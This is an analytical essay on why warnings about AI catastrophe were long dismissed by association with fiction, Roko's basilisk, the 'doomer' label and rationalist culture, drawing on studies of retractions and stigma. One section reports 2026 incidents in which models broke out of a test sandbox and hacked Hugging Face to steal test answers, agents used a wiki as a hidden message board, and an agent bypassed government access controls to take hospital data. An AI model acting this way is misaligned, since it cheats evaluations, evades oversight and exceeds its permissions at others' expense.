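Reporters sometimes added alarm that their sources had not expressed. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 *New York Times* article about the panel that Horvitz co-chaired. The article described the computer scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and said they were debating limits on research. The panel had expressed more scepticism than alarm in its report.

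But people giving warnings used films too. In April 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek opened a press article with the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, and argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss its subject as science fiction. Two months later, Elon Musk brought up *The Terminator* in a television interview about the dangers of AI. Mentioning a film is a quick way to explain an unfamiliar idea to a large audience, but it also makes it easier for them to treat the idea as fiction.

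Scientists who study the coverage also draw on films. Fast and Horvitz used Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples when they defined "loss of control" for their workers. A worker who followed those examples closely might have overlooked a dry paragraph about a machine with the wrong objective, so the films may have affected the measurement as well as the news.

The imagery is especially common in discussions of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. *Apocalypse Delayed* quotes two scholars who call references to the *Terminator* films "ubiquitous" in the study of such weapons. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) reports that a cut-out of a metallic robot stood at the entrance to an April 2024 meeting in Vienna, where diplomats discussed regulating these weapons. Similar references appear on social media. In a collection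 of tweets about Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots, *See Spot save lives* counted 400 mentions of *Terminator* and 1,041 of the television series *Black Mirror*, one episode of which features a four-legged killer robot.

The comparison is much less apt for a language model than for an armed robot, which is at least the right kind of object. In either case, the evidence does not support blaming journalists alone. They and their picture desks chose the photographs, but scientists, campaigners, officials and the public were already using the comparison.

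Newspapers also made more respectable comparisons. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of coverage in one newspaper each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. All three compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change, dangers that governments already plan for.

### What readers made of it

All these studies analyse texts, so they can show that AI and science fiction appeared together, but not that readers who saw them together took the danger less seriously. Some researchers write as if the text alone were evidence of its effect on readers. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), for example, analysed nearly 70,000 headlines to examine how alarming language contributes to negative public perceptions of AI, but headlines don't show what readers thought.

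Fast and Horvitz checked their *New York Times* results against comments on the discussion site Reddit, where mentions of losing control of AI followed a similar trend between 2010 and 2015. The newspaper could have influenced the commenters, but both could also have been reacting to the same events, such as Musk's warnings.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured readers' reactions, but only to plain text. To find out whether pictures of the Terminator made warnings look foolish, researchers would have to show people the same article with and without the picture and ask how credible they found it. Experiments on whether fiction changes opinions about AI address a related but different question. The pictures plausibly did harm, but they may also have frightened some readers into paying attention.

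### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about a future superintelligence that wanted to do as much good as possible. People would die every day until somebody built it, so it would want people in the past to have built it sooner. It might encourage them by threatening to punish anyone who knew about it and didn't help, perhaps by tormenting a simulated copy of that person. The threat could work only on people who had thought of it, so reading the post was supposedly dangerous. The idea later became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile whose gaze kills.

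The argument has an obvious flaw, because once the machine exists, punishing people for what they did in the past would use up resources and change nothing. Roko relied on theories of rational choice, popular on LessWrong, in which an agent may have reason to carry out a threat because others could predict that it would. Even under those theories, the machine has no reason to threaten people who refuse to give in to such threats.

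Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the site, deleted the post, berated Roko and banned discussion of the subject for about five years. He later explained that he had not thought the argument was correct, but had been angry that someone who believed they had found a harmful idea would publish it. But the ban made a much better story than the post, because it looked as if a website devoted to clear thinking had suppressed an idea out of fear.

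Because LessWrong had banned discussion of the basilisk, curious readers had to look elsewhere. RationalWiki, a site that volunteers founded in 2007 partly to refute pseudoscience and document crank ideas, published a long account of the affair. Many newcomers therefore learned about the basilisk from a site that also covered homeopathy and creationism. In July 2014, the month Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in Britain, *Slate* ran an article that called the basilisk "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time". In 2018, gossip columns reported that Musk and the musician Grimes had met through a joke about it.

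The basilisk is useless as a guide to the case for AI risk, because Good's and Bostrom's arguments do not depend on it. A person can think it absurd and still worry about a machine with the wrong goal. It spread because it was strange, easy to retell and embarrassing to people who were also giving serious warnings. It is therefore a plausible source of stigma by association, but how much harm it did is unknown. Neither Andrew Ng in 2015 nor the AI100 panel in 2016 mentioned it when they dismissed the danger, and both had other reasons. It may have mattered more to journalists and casual readers, who were likely to come across it when they first searched for LessWrong.

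Wikipedia probably reached more readers than RationalWiki did, but its part in this history is unclear. Researchers could use old versions of its articles and editors' arguments on talk pages to check whether editors consistently grouped AI risk with transhumanism or science fiction and, if so, when they stopped, but no one seems to have published such a study. Wikipedia's rules require editors to follow published sources such as newspapers and academic books, so its articles may simply have reflected how the subject was regarded elsewhere.

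### "Doomer"

The word "doomer" is older than the dispute about AI. In the 2000s it referred to people who expected civilisation to collapse as oil ran out. In 2018 it became the name of an internet cartoon character, a young man in a black beanie who smokes and has given up on the future. Around the same time, people began to use it for those who thought it was too late to do anything about climate change.

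By 2023 "doomer" was a common name for people who thought AI catastrophe likely. The word drew on their own vocabulary, since members of the rationalist community had long talked about "doom" and asked each other for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Opponents who wanted faster progress in AI added the dismissive "-er". When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, *The Economist* described the dispute as one between "doomers" and "boomers".

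The pair of labels suited a debate that was already splitting in two. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They identify the choice between slowing AI down and speeding it up as a central part of public argument about the technology.

"Doomer" is a misleading name for many of the people it is applied to. In the climate debate it meant someone who had given up, but most of the people called doomers in the AI debate are campaigning for governments or companies to act. The word also groups Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks catastrophe is unlikely but the risk far from negligible, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain. And a critic who calls Hinton a doomer is calling him gloomy, which is no reason to think he is wrong.

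The label is no longer always hostile. David Krueger used it in the title of a memoir, and a largely sympathetic Freethink article applied "doomerism" to Norbert Wiener, who died in 1964. Nobody seems to have measured how often the press used the word before and after 2023, or whether it makes readers trust a scientist less.

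## Why did the association weaken after 2022?

The warnings gained ground unevenly. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, and prominent scientists repeatedly warned of extinction in interviews. Then "we moved on", the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy recalled in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* in March 2026. People used AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. Six months after the Centre's piece, a resignation post about the same danger got more than 100 million views.

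Any explanation has to fit the lull as well as the two peaks. Respected scientists publicly backed the warnings in 2023. AI systems became visibly capable, and by 2026 some were breaking into other organisations' computers. Many people also had their own reasons to dislike the industry, such as concerns about electricity bills and jobs. Attention may also have attracted more attention, as it does in many scares, whether or not they are justified.

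### Hinton, Bengio and the 2023 statement

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer thought so. Yoshua Bengio, who had once blamed such fears on science fiction, changed his mind around the same time and told the BBC that he felt "lost". That August, he wrote on his website that he had cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years.

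Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were hard to dismiss by association. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, and they had no history with cryonics or the Extropians. Deep learning researchers had told Stuart Russell that he belonged to an obsolete branch of the field, but nobody could say that to Hinton or Bengio.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. David Krueger had suggested the format, and the organisers left out remedies because they thought a list would dilute the message. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Lennard 2026, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*). Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did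 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many professors. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

The organisers addressed stigma in the statement's preface. They wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to make it widely known how many experts had such concerns. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that many people in the field expressed them only in private. The statement added Hinton's reputation to the cause and, if Hendrycks was right, also showed researchers who were already worried that others shared their concerns.

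The executives' signatures gave critics a new objection. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the call for a pause, did not sign this statement. According to an AFP report on TerraDaily, he asked why anyone who really believed in existential risk was "working on this at all".

After May 2023, people could no longer plausibly say that no serious AI researcher believed the warnings. But Hinton and Bengio said they had changed their minds because machines were improving faster than they had expected, so the scientists' standing was not an independent cause of the change. Their standing also did not hold the public's attention, which faded even though Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

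Some critics never deferred to people like Hinton and Bengio. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the sociologist Alex Hanna granted that they had "all this scientific credibility" but said they had "really gotten lost in the sauce". Hanna preferred to listen to people who evaluate actual harms.

### Models that broke out of a test

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, had escaped from a closed test environment. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and stopped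 the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

On 28 July, employees of competing AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a "real risk" of progress accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

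The letter is milder than the 2023 statement and does not mention extinction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Still, the danger the signers described is close to the one I. J. Good described. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment about "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", using Good's phrase from 1965. In 2009 the AAAI panel had reported "overall skepticism" about that idea.

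Another episode came to light on 4 September. Researchers reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had received some twenty edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had been using the wiki as a message board. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and Nolan (2026) writes that unnamed employees admitted they had known for weeks.

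OpenAI then promised to publish such cases regularly. In two of the first six, models left notes for themselves during training (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). One note told the model to "feel no obligation to be subservient", and another advised it to "be transparent only if asked". By 16 October the company had disclosed 19 incidents. In one that it rated critical, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, though it had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

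Bengio offered an explanation in an essay that September, which Forlini quotes. He thought that automated graders had rewarded cheating in earlier training, because when a grader misses the cheating "it pays out anyway". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described the same fault in a hypothetical cleaning robot in 2016. Ten years later, OpenAI's models broke into another company to steal the answers to their own test.

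These incidents are good evidence that trained systems will break rules to get a high score, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the safeguards against hacking were off during the Hugging Face test and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Philip Ball (2026), who reports this in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, concludes that the problem was OpenAI's poor security, not an uncontrollable machine.

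The Hugging Face break-in and the wiki story came out before the resignation of 8 September. OpenAI published its list of incidents afterwards, so the list may have kept the subject in the news, but it cannot explain why the resignation attracted so much attention.

### Three resignations

Between 2024 and 2026, three researchers left leading AI companies with public warnings. Lichtenberg (2026) compares their audiences in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

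| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic, previously OpenAI |
| Warning | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | The companies were "gambling with our lives" |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | More than 100 million within days |
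| Opposition to data centres | Pollsters barely tracked it | Becoming a majority | Well established |

The speaker's standing does not explain why Coxon drew more views than Leike. Leike had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, while Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, rather than on safety. The counts cover different periods, and X counts a view each time a post is displayed, so one person can account for several views, but neither problem comes close to explaining a gap this large.

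Wording probably explains some of it. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but in the line he quotes, Leike complains about a company's priorities, and Sharma's warning of peril was vague. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes his further claim that senior staff softened this for the press and admitted their fear in private. His colleagues could confirm or deny such a specific claim about them.

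Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. His reply drew 37.2 million views. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

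Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and was admitting that the company had no solution, so readers had less reason to suspect a grudge than they would with a departing employee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* credits the endorsement with making the warning "vastly more explosive". Many readers were still suspicious and took the post for fear marketing by a company that was weeks from selling shares to the public. The post was evidence of what people at Anthropic believed, but their belief could still be mistaken.

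### The data-centre backlash

Public opinion had also changed. According to Lichtenberg, three organisations that track attitudes to data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, all found that opposition became a majority in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. At least 71% opposed having a data centre nearby, a larger share than opposed having a nuclear plant nearby. In the first three months of the year, local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. In a Pew poll about AI itself that Salon (2026) cites, 16% of Americans expected it to be good for society and 40% expected it to be bad.

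The timing fits. Sharma and Coxon left the same company seven months apart, and most of the backlash came between their departures. Hinton had no such anger to draw on in 2023, because ChatGPT was a few months old and people were mostly astonished by it.

But people can dislike data centres without holding any view about superintelligence, and distrust of the industry can also make them doubt a warning from inside it. Solnit reports that some people suspected Coxon's post was a publicity stunt, and that many were reluctant to believe anything the industry told them. A person who distrusts AI companies can easily accept that they are behaving irresponsibly and still doubt that their products could kill everyone. Coxon claimed both, and view counts cannot show which claim people were responding to.

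### Availability cascades

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what they called an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of examples. When someone voices a fear in public, people who hear it can recall it more easily, so it seems more plausible to them and they repeat it. Some people join in because they treat everyone else's alarm as information. Others join in, or keep quiet about their doubts, to protect their reputations.

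As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

The same mechanism could have worked in the other direction before 2022. If researchers kept their worries to themselves because they expected colleagues to laugh, the danger would have looked less plausible to everyone else, and more people would have kept quiet. The organisers of the 2023 statement evidently thought something like this was happening. This account of the early years is plausible but hard to confirm, because few researchers recorded the worries they chose not to voice.

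A cascade explains how large a reaction grew better than it explains why the reaction began when it did. The trigger may be as arbitrary as which accounts happened to share a post first. That makes the idea hard to test on a single case, because almost any sudden burst of attention would fit it. But it does imply that attention based only on repetition should fade when people stop repeating the claim, as happened after 2023. If interest lasts longer this time, new incidents are a more likely reason than Coxon's post.

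No single explanation covers both peaks. Progress in AI and the scientists it persuaded explain much of the 2023 peak, when the warnings became respectable among researchers. They explain much less about why a junior employee reached a mass audience in 2026. Hubinger's endorsement, public anger and the cascade all seem to have contributed to that, but three resignations are too few to show how much each did.

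### The critics of September 2026

Some publications still treated warnings of AI catastrophe as fringe speculation. In August 2025 The Spectator (2025) called the practice of stating one's p(doom) "pseudo-scientific". Two months later the magazine ran a review by James Ball (2025), *The end is nigh*, under a line describing a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as part "third-rate sci-fi". After Coxon resigned, Jacobin ran *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) under a still from *Terminator 2*. But the critics had different reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

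In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted his account of what AI companies' staff believed. Marcus's main objection was that he had never seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill people to killing every last one. He had already told AFP in 2023 that the existential threats might be "overblown" (The Star, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, 2023).

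Asking for that explanation is reasonable, but the answer matters less for catastrophes that stop short of extinction. In the same week, Paul Christiano warned that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better methods, and that "most people could die", according to Axios. To answer him, Marcus would have to show that people could keep control, not only that some would survive losing it.

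Marcus also blamed "Doomer" talk for making the AI companies richer, saying investors put in billions more whenever somebody said AI would kill everyone. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, Mark O'Connell (2026), who published a book about transhumanists in 2017, likewise connects apocalyptic ideas to a cycle of hype and the industry's desire for investment. But AI shares fell during the alarm that month, which is hard to reconcile with the charge. A few days of trading can't settle the question, but they are evidence against the idea that fear reliably attracts investment.

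Philip Ball thought that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but that their evidence was poor. He thought Hubinger's 10% figure was "plucked out of thin air", and he complained that journalists had not asked where it came from. Coxon cited OpenAI's hacking incident when CNN asked how extinction might happen, and Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had any other evidence.

That reply is now partly out of date, because OpenAI has described 19 incidents. Ball also took from Mitchell the reassurance that the operators could have switched the model off at any time had they been paying attention. That reassurance is now weaker, because OpenAI did not learn of three of the June incidents until August or September, and operators cannot respond to misbehaviour they have not noticed. Mitchell's diagnosis of poor security has held up better, since OpenAI has now stopped models from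 reaching the live internet during training and testing, the kind of ordinary precaution that had been missing.

Ball's article ran under a line saying that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. In 2015 Andrew Ng had contrasted people who ship AI with outsiders such as Stephen Hawking. Both arguments have some force, because outsiders may misunderstand the technology and insiders may overrate it, but accepting both would leave hardly anyone whose warning would count. In October Ball argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had set the terms of the debate. That fairly describes September 2026, but Norbert Wiener and Good set many of those terms before any of these companies existed.

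Natasha Lennard did not think it mattered whether executives believed their own warnings. Either way, she argued, talk of existential risk was "highly convenient" for companies that wanted to avoid dealing with known harms, and it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Companies may well find it convenient, but Hoes and Gilardi found little sign in their experiments that it makes the public forget other harms. OpenAI's disclosures have also made it harder to separate present harms from loss of control. An agent that takes hospital data from a government website without permission is both a security problem today and a small example of a machine doing what its makers did not want.

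All four critics gave reasons that a defender of the warnings could try to answer. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, relied more directly on association. He recounted the history of the rationalist community, including abusive experiments and an interest in race science, and argued that this history matters because former members are now asking for the public's trust. The history is a good reason to look carefully at claims that rest on the community's judgement, but it has little bearing on Hinton, who reached a similar conclusion after a career spent building neural networks.

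## Does doubt about one group spread to others who share its topic?

In 2026 a critic of the rationalist community argued that its abusive experiments and its interest in race science should affect how far the public trusts its former members. Geoffrey Hinton was never a member, but he gives much the same warning about AI as they do, so some people might come to distrust him too. The best measurements of how distrust spreads in this way come from medical research, where journals publicly retract papers that turn out to be wrong or fraudulent.

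### What happens to a retracted paper's neighbours

In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) examined 1,104 retractions to see whether they harmed other papers on the same subjects. They found those papers through PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. Professional indexers tag its papers with standard subject terms, and an algorithm uses the overlap in terms to list the papers most closely related to each one. Azoulay and colleagues kept only related papers that shared no author with the retracted paper and had appeared before the retraction, so their content was already fixed when it came.

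A paper's citations rise and fall with its age, so the study also needed a comparison group. For each related paper, Azoulay and colleagues chose the articles printed immediately before and after it in the same journal issue. This gave them about 60,000 related papers and 110,000 controls.

Citations to the related papers and the controls followed the same trend until the retraction. Afterwards, citations to the related papers fell by 5.7% relative to the controls. On average, a related paper that would otherwise have received 100 citations in the years after the retraction would have received about 94. The retracted paper itself would have received about 31 instead of 100.

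The loss of six citations matters because the yearly loss grew over the following decade, with no sign of recovery, and affected dozens of papers at once. An average field lost about 75 citations in total, roughly as if somebody had deleted one of its most cited papers. The papers closest in subject to the retracted one lost the most.

The effect on related papers also depended on the reason for the retraction. In 202 cases the article was retracted for a reason that left its findings standing, such as a journal printing it twice or plagiarism in part of it. Related papers lost nothing in these cases, but they lost 8.7% when the retraction left the findings in doubt and 6.2% when it showed that the findings were unreliable.

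Azoulay and colleagues then looked at whole fields around the 589 papers whose results were clearly unusable. Compared with control fields, new papers fell by about 27%, and funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, fell by about 74%. The funding figure may exaggerate the damage because the researchers counted a grant only if it led to a paper in the field within three years. A field that produced fewer papers would therefore seem to lose money even if the NIH had kept funding the same scientists.

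### Fear or learning?

Scientists might leave a field after a retraction because they have learned that it is a dead end. Jan-Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs faked spectacular results with transistors made from organic materials. Later work suggested that those materials could not produce the results he claimed, so people who dropped the subject were right to.

They might also leave because they fear for their own reputations, and good ideas in the field are then neglected. The South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang falsely claimed to have taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Other researchers then avoided everything connected with his work, but in 2007 a Harvard group showed that some of his lesser claims contained useful insights.

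Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in two ways. One was to compare fraud with honest mistakes, using only papers whose results were unusable. If scientists were only learning which results to discard, both should have the same effect, because both leave equally little to build on. But related papers lost 7.8% of their citations after fraud and none after honest mistakes.

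They also compared scientists at universities with scientists at companies, who presumably care less about what academics think if a line of research could still lead to a product. Both groups cited the retracted papers less, and to the same extent. But university scientists also cited related papers about 5% less, while company scientists cited them about as often as before.

This is good evidence that reputation matters, but each comparison has another possible explanation. Fraud may be a sign that honest work on a question is unlikely to succeed, or that there is more undiscovered fraud in related work, whereas a contaminated sample is usually bad luck. Company scientists may also do more applied work, which depends less on any one line of basic research. Azoulay and colleagues checked this and found that university scientists had also kept citing related papers useful enough to be cited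 in a patent. They concluded that concern about status plays an important part, but that they could not rule out learning.

The same ambiguity affects the history of AI risk, since a researcher who avoided the subject in 2013 might have feared ridicule or thought the arguments were poor. Azoulay and colleagues could not fully separate fear from judgement even with exact dates, thousands of controls and a public reason for most retractions. Recollections of laboratory conversations are much weaker evidence.

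### Collaborators of the guilty

People can also lose standing through someone they once worked with. Hussinger and Pellens, in *Guilt by association*, studied 36 cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded medical research, had found a scientist guilty. They identified 856 people who had published with one of these scientists in the previous five years but had not worked on the papers named in the case. They considered only the papers these people had written without the guilty scientist.

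After the Office published its findings, citations to the innocent collaborators' papers fell by 8–9% relative to a comparison group. That group was 1,149 collaborators of scientists who held similar grants and had done nothing wrong. The innocent collaborators kept publishing as much as before, so they had not given up or lost their laboratories.

The average combines very different results for famous and obscure scientists. The least cited quarter of collaborators lost 34% of their citations, the next quarter 20% and the next about 11%, though the evidence for that figure is weaker. The most cited quarter had no significant loss. Readers can judge a well-known scientist by their own record, but they may know an obscure one mainly through their co-authors. If AI research works the same way, a link to the Extropians would have hurt an unknown student far more than it hurt an established professor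 such as Stuart Russell.

Hussinger and Pellens attribute the loss to stigma by "mere association", which affects people who formed a connection before anyone had reason to avoid it. They compare it with Hollywood during the Red Scare, when a link to a blacklisted person reduced an actor's chances of being cast, even if the link predated the blacklisting.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result: the two groups were not perfectly matched to start with, and the collaborators' papers published in the year before the official findings were already cited less. Hussinger and Pellens suggest that rumours had spread during the investigation, and papers from that year would have collected most of their citations after the news came out. But the gap may have had another cause.

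A reader might also avoid these papers for reasons other than stigma. Somebody who worked closely with a cheat may have been careless about checking data, so a reader with hundreds of papers to choose from can sensibly prefer the others. Hussinger and Pellens agree that this can be rational for the individual reader, but they think it is wasteful for science because the connection is very weak evidence about the quality of the ignored papers.

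### What audiences hold against a scientist

Citations show how other scientists treat research. *How psychedelic researchers' self-admitted substance use and their association with psychedelic culture* (Forstmann and Sagioglou, 2021) reports three experiments, with a total of 952 people, that tested whether the public also judges research by its associations. Like early writers on AI risk, scientists who study psychedelic drugs as medical treatments work on a subject that many people associate with an unusual subculture.

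In two of the experiments, a fictitious researcher admitted to having taken psychedelics. Participants thought this researcher less professional and impartial, but did not rate the research itself lower. In the other experiment, the researcher presented work at a scientific conference. Some participants read that the conference's social programme included activities typical of psychedelic culture. Others read about a programme that, according to Warren's summary for the British Psychological Society, offered a brewery tour and an exhibition of postmodern art. People who read about the psychedelic programme considered the research less valid, less true and more biased, but only if they had never taken psychedelics.

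This is the closest parallel to how AI warnings appeared alongside stranger topics in the 2000s. The research was the same in both versions and only the surrounding events differed, much as LessWrong published essays about machine goals alongside posts about freezing the dead. The result for people with personal experience also suggests that members of such a community may underestimate the problem because the surroundings don't look strange to them.

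Forstmann said in PsyPost's *Self-admitted psychedelic use and association with psychedelic culture harm perception of researchers* (2021) that people could have reacted this way for many reasons and that the mechanism was still unknown. Participants may have found the culture embarrassing, or they may have doubted the motives of someone at such an event, guessing that this person was an enthusiast who wanted the drugs to work. The paper's advice to psychedelic scientists applies in either case. According to Times Higher Education's *Is it still too dangerous for researchers to admit drug use?*, the advice was that the way they present themselves affects how the public sees their research, whether or not people's inferences are justified.

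People doubt a scientist's claims much more when they suspect the scientist's motives. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues gave 439 students and 199 American adults scientific claims on unfamiliar subjects, such as that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a criticism of the study or of the scientist. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale, and the table shows how far each criticism moved the average rating against the claim.

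| Criticism | Students | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

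Learning that the scientist had taken money from the foot powder's maker did as much damage as learning that the study had no control group. Learning that the scientist was poorly trained or had a reputation for sloppiness had no significant effect.

If this carries over to AI, calling warnings of extinction a sales pitch does more damage than calling the people who give them amateurs. It would also mean that the AI executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement made it easier to doubt, even as they lent it authority. The finding about training may not extend to someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no degree, because every scientist in the experiment had the title "Dr." Participants also knew nothing about the subjects Barnes and colleagues chose, so they had little to go on except the scientist's character, whereas people who have used a chatbot every day for a year have other evidence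 about AI.

Barnes and colleagues asked people only about the criticised scientist's own claim, so their results can't show whether an attack on one scientist also makes people doubt others who work on the same subject.

### Killer robots

Fiction such as *The Terminator* is a different kind of association because it involves no misconduct. In Good Authority, a political science publication, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe an experiment testing fiction's influence on opinions about autonomous weapons. They asked 1,000 Americans what they thought of such weapons and which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the questions about films first, so that killer robots would already be on their minds. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots".

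Neither change made a significant difference to opinion overall. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first, but these fans were a small part of the sample. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots".

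These results are evidence against a common belief among the campaign's opponents, that Hollywood had frightened the public. They also don't support the opposite worry, that people dismiss a danger when it is linked to Hollywood. If people did this, the phrase "killer robots" should have made them less opposed to the weapons. But Young and Carpenter asked people about the weapons, not about the credibility of the campaigners, and someone can oppose armed robots and still think the campaigners are cranks.

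Campaigners had taken the risk of ridicule very seriously. Carpenter interviewed leading advocates and attended campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), and gives a shorter history in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). Scientists and philosophers concerned about military robots asked disarmament organisations for help several years before any campaign existed. The organisations turned them down, partly because they worried people would call the issue science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. They launched a campaign only in April 2013, six years after scientists first raised the alarm.

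Once the campaigners had started, they decided to use the label "killer robots" themselves. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament campaigns, explained the approach with a line from *Game of Thrones*, "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". The campaign put the label in its name and press releases and had a friendly robot as its mascot, but it talked to governments about the laws of war and human control.

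The organisations were right to expect the accusation. According to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* in the formal debate at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014. The speakers who did were defending autonomous weapons and wanted to portray the campaign as hype. One expert opened a slideshow with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective". Delegates from 87 countries were there to discuss autonomous weapons, so the tactic did not keep the subject off the agenda.

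In Carpenter's history, the association with fiction seems to have hurt the cause before the campaign began, because organisations expected ridicule and stayed away. There was little sign that it did harm among the public. Disarmament groups' limited staff and the fact that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist may also have contributed to the delay. Young and Carpenter's experiment cannot show how people would have reacted in 2007, because it took place after the campaign had made the subject more familiar.

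### What people said about the extinction statement

Some direct evidence about AI comes from *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism. Rethink Priorities had already found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new group of 1,101 Americans for their opinions and reasons, and sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed into categories. One answer could count in several categories.

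Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems were more important, often climate change. Another 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet. Smaller groups wrote that people would always control AI (8.8%), that its benefits mattered (8.8%) or that it could not do such harm, often because it had no feelings or consciousness (5%).

Only 2.9%, about ten people, mentioned science fiction. One of them wrote, "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". None of the headings was about the people behind the warning, such as effective altruists, transhumanists or technology executives.

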